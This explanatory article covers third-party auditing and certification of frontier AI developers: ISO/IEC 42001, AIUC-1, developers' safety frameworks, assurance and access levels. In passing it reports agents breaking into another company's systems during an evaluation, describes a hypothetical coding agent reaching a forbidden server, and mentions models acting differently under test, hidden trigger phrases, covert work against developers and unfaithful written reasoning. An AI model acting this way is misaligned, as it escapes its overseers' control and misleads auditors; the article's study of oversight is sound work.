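# Third-party audit and certification of AI developers' safety practices

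## What do audit and certification mean for an AI developer?

In a third-party audit, someone independent of an AI developer systematically checks what the company claims about safety and what it does, using criteria fixed beforehand. Certification adds an outside body's formal declaration, valid for a set time, that an organisation, product or system meets a named standard. Manufacturing, food, aviation and finance have long relied on such checks. They are new for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, and several of the institutions that make the checks work in other industries do not yet exist for AI. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety have nevertheless already agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

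### Who checks, and what the words mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who makes them. A first-party check is one a company makes of itself. A second-party check is one a customer makes of a supplier, as a carmaker might inspect the firm that makes its brakes. The customer counts as a second party because it has an interest in using what it checks. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

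An outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control is doing a first-party check. A contract alone does not determine the category, so an auditor whom the company pays can still count as a third party. The fee is relevant to impartiality, a separate quality that ISO and IEC define as objectivity about the outcome. The 2020 vocabulary lists consumer-protection regulators as second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

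Four activities are easy to confuse. In the AI industry, an *evaluation* is usually a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, researchers might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The result is a measurement, and somebody has to decide what score would be unacceptable before it can be used to pass or fail the model.

In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information, including evaluations, and judges how far the developer meets requirements set beforehand. These requirements can come from a published standard, the law, or the developer's own policies. Those policies matter here because many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards they trigger. An audit against such a framework can establish that the company followed it, but not that the framework is adequate.

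*Certification* is the statement a third party issues once it has decided that the requirements are met. It conveys assurance but, as ISO and IEC note, not a legal guarantee. *Accreditation* is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. It notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

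### The chain in a factory

A factory that makes water pumps, for example, might want a certificate to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO wrote the standard, the factory chooses a certifier, and a national accreditation body vouches for the certifier. The certifier follows ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), which covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems.

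Bureau Veritas' *The certification process* describes the large certifier's own procedure. The first-stage audit establishes whether the factory is ready by checking whether managers understand the standard, what the management system covers, and how the factory audits itself. In the second stage, the auditor examines the management system and reports findings. A failure to meet a specific requirement is a non-conformity. A pressure gauge overdue for calibration would probably be a minor one, while a major one affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Several minor non-conformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one because together they may point to a systemic failure, according to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in *Major nonconformity* by ERA, the EU's railway agency.

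The factory then has a limited time to respond. Recalibrating the gauge is a correction, while finding out that nobody was responsible for the calibration list and assigning someone to it is a corrective action, because it removes the cause. Without the corrective action, the next auditor could find another overdue gauge and record a repeat finding. TÜV NORD, a German certifier, issues a certificate only after reviewing the audit team's information and accepting both the corrections and the corrective actions.

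The certificate lasts three years. The certifier conducts shorter surveillance audits at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a full reassessment before the certificate expires. If problems arise during the three years, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and may visit a suspended client unannounced. Bureau Veritas lifts a suspension once the client has corrected the non-conformities and the certifier has verified that the system complies.

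All of this concerns the way the plant is run. Nobody has certified any particular pump.

### The same chain at a frontier developer

Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed something like the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Until such a body produces a standard, auditors have the companies' own frameworks, some general management standards and a few new laws to work with.

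OpenAI has outside assessors, but whether they are independent auditors is open to argument. In November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research groups that examine AI models for safety risks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet.

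The ISO/IEC test is about control. The reported restrictions limit what the assessors may see and whom they may question, but there is no report that OpenAI dictates their conclusions, so "first-party" is probably too harsh a label for METR or Apollo. It fits Goodfire better, because Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. A more basic reason to hesitate over the word "audit" is that the work includes good research questions rather than requirements set in advance that a company can meet or fail. Apollo, for instance, will ask whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch them. OpenAI nonetheless presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

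Nobody oversees the auditors. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for filling this gap. The paper is by more than forty researchers, some of whom work for the groups that would do the auditing. It proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit corporation that sets rules for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and disciplines them.

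The later steps of audit and certification are weak or missing for AI developers. Outside testers find faults and developers fix them, but most evaluations run under individual confidential contracts. Outsiders therefore have no common scale of minor and major findings, and they can rarely tell whether a developer removed the cause of a fault or only patched one instance. There was also little resembling the scheduled return visits of a surveillance audit. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, assessments were one-off snapshots, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI will last four months, which is longer than a snapshot but still not a schedule of return visits. Buyers can find accredited certification for some aspects of AI, but there is no agreed standard for frontier safety, so there is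 no certificate based on one that a regulator or customer could see suspended.

### Why publication is not enough

Developers already publish a lot, including long reports on each new model, usually called system cards. One could ask why readers should not judge a developer's safety practices from these publications.

Much of the relevant evidence is confidential, often for good reason. A company that published exactly how someone might use its model to build a biological weapon, or how its safeguards work, would help the people it wants to stop. Other evidence concerns models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test. Brundage and colleagues think companies could and should disclose more than they do. That would help, but disclosure cannot cover these cases.

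Public information also takes expertise to interpret. A reassuring test score means little without the precise test conditions, which system cards often omit, and it takes a specialist to judge whether the result would carry over to ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

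The developer also selects what to publish. It decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but it loses money by waiting, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. This can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of the auditing paper, told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*) that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

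Financial auditing is the obvious model for auditing AI developers. An accountant reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books. In principle, a large customer could send its own inspectors to an AI developer, but few customers have the expertise, and each would be repeating the others' work. A shared third-party audit avoids both problems, and insurers want one for much the same reason. Customers and insurers must then trust the auditor instead of the company, and auditors can fail too, as the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed. This is why it matters that no one oversees the auditors of AI developers.

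### Model, product, organisation

"Auditing AI" can mean auditing a model, a product or an organisation. The model is the trained network itself, which auditors examine mainly by testing its behaviour. The product is the model and the software around it, including filters, instructions, and tools such as a web browser or access to a customer's files. The organisation is the company, including its computers, security, staff and process for deciding when a model is ready. ISO and IEC allow any of the three to be assessed.

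Audit conclusions about one part of a developer's work do not transfer to another. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a laboratory may be used in a product that gives it new capabilities. Testing a well-filtered product does not show how the unfiltered version that employees use behaves. Nor can tests of a model's answers show whether a thief could copy its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because that depends on locks, passwords and who holds them. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the risk of the whole from one part examined in isolation.

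An audit of a developer's safety practices is mainly an audit of the organisation. Auditors largely check promises and duties that only the organisation, not a model, can fulfil, such as running certain tests before release, holding back a model that crosses a threshold, and reporting serious incidents. Harm can also occur before there is any product, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation.

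Practice has lagged behind this reasoning. Up to the end of 2025, outside assessors focused on models and seldom examined governance or safety culture. An organisational audit still needs model tests, because a company with exemplary procedures may train a dangerous model, and an auditor who read only the procedures would miss it.

### From voluntary tests to the first mandates

Between 2023 and 2025, outside scrutiny was voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested some models before release and identified safety issues that the developers then addressed. Late in that period, METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for rating confidence in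 an audit's conclusions.

In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on auditing standards but does not conduct audits itself. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, followed at the end of that month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Binding duties have come from the states, mainly Illinois and California. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, likens the auditors' future role to that of financial accounting firms. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. On 3 December the accord's signatories accepted the year-end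 deadline for hiring an auditor, and each aims for an independent committee of its board to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

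## Against which standards is a developer judged?

Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise under the White House accord through assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who may conduct them or what independence requires. The criteria could differ just as much, since an auditor hired by a company might use an international standard for managing AI, a certificate for individual AI agents, the developer's own safety framework, or public guidance. Passing an audit against one of these is weak evidence that a developer would pass against another.

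### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. To be certified, a company must run a management system, meaning the roles, rules and routines it uses to handle the risks of its AI. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

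ISO/IEC 42001 has ten clauses. The first three cover scope and terms, and the other seven set requirements on subjects ranging from the company's context and leadership to performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*, a guide by the compliance vendor Nexurion. The controls cover subjects such as impact assessments, training data, event logs and suppliers. The company declares which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out. The certifier then samples evidence that the company operates the controls it declared.

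Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. A developer must decide how to monitor its systems, but the standard does not specify how often anyone must review the results or how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

Clause 10.2, on non-conformity and corrective action, is stricter. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its internal AI systems ran for a week with logging switched off. Switching it back on corrects the fault but does not by itself satisfy the clause, even if logging never fails again. The developer must also find out why this happened, check whether other systems have the same problem, take whatever action is needed to stop it recurring, and later review whether that action worked. It must keep records of all this, which the certifier can ask for at the next surveillance audit.

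A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for any body that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in 2025, after some large developers already had their certificates. The British Standards Institution (BSI) said at the time that qualified auditors were scarce. *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*, in National Technology News, reported BSI's further claim that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them were AI developers themselves. BSI sells certification, so it gains from complaining about unqualified rivals, but the complaint is fair because an AI developer that audits other AI developers has a conflict of interest. In January 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited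 for ISO/IEC 42001 by the UK's accreditation service.

### Who holds the certificate, and for what

CEPA reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates held by Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations.

Google's certification covers products that customers use: Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, is not on the list, so the certification is little help to someone who wants to know how DeepMind decides that a model is safe to release.

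Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had received accredited certification for its "AI management system". Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, issued the certificate. The announcement describes policies, testing and oversight in general terms but does not list the models, products or offices that the certificate covers.

Schellman also audited IBM, and certified the management system under which IBM builds its Granite models. IBM described the certificate as one "for our flagship Granite models", which is imprecise because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the management system, not the models.

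Each of these certificates gives customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI and found that it meets the standard. CEPA points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending e-mail or issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that also offers insurance for agents, launched a standard for them in 2025 called AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to audit against both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, says that AIUC-1 concerns individual agents and agent systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns governance of the organisation.

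According to AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, outside auditors assess the client's controls and AIUC runs the technical tests. Sensiba's auditors examine production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC's testers attack the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

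The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force. Under several of them, the client must have outside experts test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside its remit and misuse of its tools. This is more frequent than the yearly visit under ISO/IEC 42001, which makes sense for software that may change every week. KPMG (2026) obtained a certificate for a single platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent will read.

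A pass under AIUC-1 is recent evidence about one agent in one configuration. It does not fully guarantee results, because the rules on outside testing require tests at set intervals but set no maximum failure rate. A figure such as 900 tests shows how much testing was done, but a buyer would also want to know how many attacks succeeded and how many successes AIUC would have tolerated.

AIUC-1 also does little to address the dangers that frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on. Only two of its 51 requirements deal with the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Both require the client to "implement or document" guardrails, so on a literal reading documentation may be enough. These requirements are reasonable for a company that builds a customer-service agent on another firm's model and depends on that firm's safeguards, but they are weak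 for the firm that trained the model.

Unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. In the ISO system, separate bodies write the standard, accredit and certify. AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that helped develop the standard. AIUC's insurance business may discourage it from certifying bad agents, but only those it insures, because it can expect to pay claims on them. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

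On 19 October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems, such as who can log in and how it protects customers' data, against criteria that the AICPA publishes. The accountant then gives an opinion in a report, not a certificate, and customers usually read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

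The two standards complement each other reasonably well. An agent may behave perfectly in tests while anyone in the office can change its instructions, and a SOC 2 examination is better suited to catching that. The AICPA is revising SOC 2, however. It opened a consultation on new criteria in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and comments close on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Neither standard was written for deciding whether to train or release a frontier model.

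### The developer's own safety framework

Safety frameworks do address that decision. Of the four kinds of criteria, they relate most closely to people's worries about frontier AI, and an auditor can use them to check whether the company kept its commitments.

The problem with judging a company against its own safety policy is that the company writes the policy and can change it. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

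Under the old wording, an auditor would ask whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate and, if not, whether it had paused. Under the new wording, the company can continue with inadequate safeguards and still comply if its lead over rivals is too small to require a pause. The auditor now has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on rivals' unreleased models that neither Anthropic nor the auditor can see.

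A developer can have good reasons to loosen its framework in this way. If one developer pauses and the others do not, less careful companies may end up building the most capable models. Developers also wrote their first frameworks with little evidence about which tests and safeguards would work, and it would be odd to hold them to every early guess. A rule against ever loosening a framework would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

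Still, a developer's freedom to revise its own commitments is a serious problem for any system that counts repeat findings. If a developer deletes a requirement after failing it in two audits, the third audit cannot record another failure of it. This can happen without bad faith, because a company has most reason to reconsider the commitments it finds hardest to keep.

An auditor can limit the damage by judging past conduct against the policy version in force at the time, and by listing every commitment the developer has since weakened or removed, along with any open findings attached to it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assess companies against applicable regulation and industry best practice as well as stated policies, and to define their own metrics instead of only validating the ones the company selected. This would stop a developer from avoiding every finding by rewriting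 its policies, but it depends on auditors agreeing on what best practice is.

### Public guidance

One source of standards is guidance from public bodies. The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It describes desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and CEPA notes that it has no official certification comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can check a company's claim to follow the framework, but the company cannot formally pass or fail.

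Newer guidance deals mostly with agents. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* extends the Australian government's technical standard for AI in public agencies. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a quality management standard to help providers of "high-risk" AI systems comply with EU law. None of these is a standard for frontier development, which would specify, for example, how good a model may become at hacking before its developer must stop and add safeguards.

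### One requirement under all four

The differences are easier to see with a single requirement. For example, a developer might use a coding agent internally that can run commands and call outside services. Monitoring software is supposed to raise an alarm if the agent does something it should not. One Friday night, the agent contacts a server it is not permitted to reach. The software raises an alarm, but nobody reads it until Monday.

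An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask for the monitoring procedure, the name of the person responsible, the event logs and a sample of past alarms with a record of what staff did about each. If the procedure gives staff an hour to respond, the unread alarm is a non-conformity, and clause 10.2 requires the developer to deal with the cause, which might be that no one was on duty at weekends. If the procedure allows three days, staff met the deadline. The auditor could still question whether three days is reasonable given the risks the developer identified, but that finding would be harder to justify.

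An AIUC-1 auditor would be more interested in how the agent reached the server. The standard requires technical limits on what an agent can do, monitoring that alerts staff when it exceeds them, and logs of its actions. The auditor would ask for the list of services the agent may use, the configuration that enforces it, and the logs. Testers would then try to make the agent break the limits. In AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the auditor checks which tools the agent may call, how much money it may move and whether the system recorded each call, and a separate test tries to make it exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so an agent can obtain the certificate without it. The certificate covers only identified systems, so if the developer had submitted its customer-service product and not its internal coding agent,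 the Friday incident would fall outside the audit.

An auditor judging a developer against its own safety framework has to start from the framework's wording. If the developer wrote "we monitor all internal agents for attempts to exceed their permissions", the auditor would ask for an inventory of agents and compare it with the monitoring records. An agent missing from the records would be a finding. An alarm left unread for a weekend probably would be too, although the developer could reply that it promised to monitor and did. If the developer wrote only that it is "exploring" monitoring, it has made no commitment that it could fail to meet.

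An auditor working from public guidance would have to turn general advice into questions. NIST's framework calls for monitoring AI systems in production and for plans that cover incident response and how to override a system. An auditor would therefore ask to see the plan and evidence that staff have practised shutting the agent down. The Australian addendum is firmer, though it binds government agencies, not developers. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, and the addendum suggests watching for drift in an agent's goals and dividing responsibility for the monitoring. By that measure, a weekend with no one on duty looks like a failure to assign responsibility. An auditor could record this as a recommendation, but no certificate would depend on it.

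Whichever criteria apply, the judgment depends heavily on what the logs contain. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* treats such records as a way to detect misuse and near misses. Many developers also keep the "reasoning" that a model writes out before it acts. AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to tell financial institutions not to treat this reasoning as authoritative evidence, because it may not reflect the steps the model actually took. AIUC instead recommends verifiable records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and consequences. In the Friday case, those records would establish which command contacted the server and under whose credentials, while the model's own account of why it did so would at best suggest what to investigate.

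### Do process standards only certify paperwork?

Criteria can concern a process, such as "staff review every alarm within an hour", or an outcome, such as "the agent carries out fewer than one in a thousand unauthorised commands in testing". ISO/IEC 42001 consists almost entirely of process criteria. Critics often object that such standards reward companies for writing procedures, so a developer could document its risk process thoroughly, obtain every required signature and still have a dangerous model.

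Taken literally, the objection is wrong about how the audits are meant to work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the first stage does concentrate on documents and design, but it typically takes only a day or two. The second typically lasts one to three weeks, during which auditors interview staff and observe the processes in operation. A procedure that exists only on paper should fail this stage, because someone would have to produce the alarms, explain what they did about them and show that last year's fix is still in place. This account of normal practice comes from people who promote certification, and a hurried auditor could do much less, though that would be a fault in the audit rather than in the standard.

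Outcome tests also have gaps. A test result applies only to the version tested, so if the developer changes the model next month, there must be a process to ensure that someone repeats the test. Some outcomes are also impossible to test directly. Auditors cannot wait for catastrophes to measure how often a model helps cause them, so they must partly rely on whether the developer looks for warning signs and acts on them. Even AIUC-1, which involves many adversarial prompts, mostly requires clients to have safeguards and run tests.

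The reply does not answer a stronger version of the objection, which is that a developer can follow its procedures faithfully and still accept far too much risk, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own risk criteria. If two developers discovered the same dangerous capability, and one held its model back while the other released it, both could keep their certificates as long as each followed its documented process. More interviews would not fix this, since the auditor would find that everyone did what the procedure required. The standard lacks a limit on acceptable risk set by someone other than the developer.

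## How is a developer audited, and how sure can the conclusion be?

Two audits of the same developer against the same criteria can deserve very different levels of confidence. One auditor might spend three weeks sending prompts to a single model, while the other spends six months reading logs and questioning staff. The most detailed proposal for auditing a frontier developer comes from Brundage and colleagues, who adapt the ordinary steps of an audit to AI companies and grade the result by how much the auditor had to take on trust.

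### From scope to report

An audit begins with a contract that sets which risks, systems and parts of the company the auditor will examine, and against which criteria. A developer usually runs many models at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship model may describe it accurately but miss the riskiest system. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let the auditor widen the scope during the work. They also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register an experiment. Widening the scope conflicts slightly with planning tests in advance, so auditors who do it should record which tests were planned and which were improvised.

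An access agreement then sets out what the auditor may see, how to store it and who settles disputes. Developers worry about leaks, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or on laptops that the company monitors. The auditor's tests also need protection. If the company could watch them or keep the prompts, it could train its next model on them, and that model's score would partly reflect memorisation. Auditors can hide recognisable strings in their test material to check later whether a model was trained on it.

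A company may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The prototype report in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is stricter. Its lowest rating is "inadequate access", which ranks below failure to meet baseline industry expectations, and if one stage of a system's life cycle receives that rating, the whole system does too. This order makes sense because a company that expected a bad result could otherwise get a better rating by withholding its records.

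The auditor next reads documents such as risk assessments, release checklists, incident reports and minutes of meetings. These establish what is supposed to happen, and interviews help the auditor find out what actually happens. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no earlier proposal for auditing AI developers covers whether the people involved understand the systems they are building. An engineer might describe the release procedure perfectly without knowing what kinds of misbehaviour the monitoring software misses.

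The auditor also samples records, and it is important that the auditor rather than the developer chooses the sample. For instance, the auditor might choose ten past releases and check that each was approved before launch and that every required test was completed.

In the technical tests, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own evaluations and runs others that the auditor has designed. Repetition can catch ordinary mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists biased scoring and unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt among the problems that replication reveals. The auditor should also confirm that the tested model is the one the company has deployed. Even a careful result may not carry over to ordinary use, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Alex Mallen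 of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

The developer then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and object to preliminary conclusions. The auditor records the objections and the replies, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

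The developer may also fix faults before publication. This is good for safety, but if the final report describes only the repaired state, an auditor who finds the same fault a year later will have no earlier finding to compare it with. The report should therefore list the faults fixed during the audit as well as those still open.

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them (including refused access), the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Outsiders cannot see what the company cut, so they must rely almost entirely on that statement to judge the summary. The company could reasonably remove the exact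 prompts that defeat a safeguard, but not the fact that the safeguard failed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion can support |
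|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements; interviews with a few key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | Standard tests and a review of documents turned up no glaring problem in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key models; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it claims in the areas examined |
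| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | That nobody has a completely novel way to evade the checks | The company complies, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could |

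At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not whether staff ignore those documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields, but they include it because it still provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

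AAL-2 provides much more assurance than AAL-1 because the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. An auditor with several months and a sample of the logs can catch sloppy practice, or notice that a company published only its favourable test results. The auditor will still miss problems outside the sample and determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, and want those with the most advanced systems to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

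An AAL-1 engagement could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, according to an estimate given with very high uncertainty. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, so audits are probably limited less by cost than by a shortage of qualified auditors or a developer's reluctance to open its files.

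### How accountants grade assurance

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. An accountant who reviews a company's figures gives limited assurance, usually by stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented.

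AAL-1 follows the first pattern. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Their sample for AAL-2 is a positive statement that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

AAL-2 differs from reasonable assurance, however, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, whereas financial auditors are supposed to look for material misstatements caused by fraud as well as by error. In this respect AAL-3 is closer to an ordinary financial audit. Readers who learn that an AI developer has "passed an audit" will probably think of something like a financial audit, but an AAL-1 engagement provides much less assurance. Under the White House accord, the reviewer need not even be called an auditor,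 since NPR reports that signatories pledged to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator".

### Access is not assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar set of labels that describes only what an outside tester receives. Its three access levels combine access to the model, information about it and time.

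At Access Level 1 ("black-box" access), testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. They may also test versions without safety training, switch filters off and read the model's written-out reasoning. The developer provides basic information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. At Access Level 2 ("grey-box" access), testers can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and retrain it on their own data to find out whether it has abilities that are normally hidden. They also receive a detailed description of the company's internal evaluations. At Access Level 3 ("white-box" access), testers can examine the model's internal workings, and the developer gives them full evaluation reports and transcripts.

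Deeper access helps because nobody can try every possible prompt. A developer might have trained a model, deliberately or not, to misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase. A tester with black-box access would have to guess the phrase, while one who can inspect or alter the model's internals has other ways to look for the problem. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that AI governance now demands. The argument is persuasive for a claim such as "the model has no hidden goals", but less so for one such as "the filter blocks these known attacks", which testers can check quite well from outside.

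Testers also need enough time. All three of Charnock and colleagues' access levels allow at least 20 business days, which is the appropriate period for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of two models that Anthropic released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short to meet Access Level 1, however much of the model the testers can see. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

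The access levels and the AALs are easy to confuse because both run from limited to deep. A tester at Access Level 3 could examine every number inside a model and still not know whether the company had ignored its safety team when it released the model. Finding that out takes interviews and decision records, which are part of an audit of the organisation.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work into three types by purpose. In "confirmation", assessors check the developer's own evaluations by repeating them, reviewing the methods, or examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In "robustness" work, assessors use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In "supplementation", outside experts provide knowledge the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Supplementation would often not count as a third-party check in the ISO/IEC sense, because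 the experts are helping to build the company's internal assessment.

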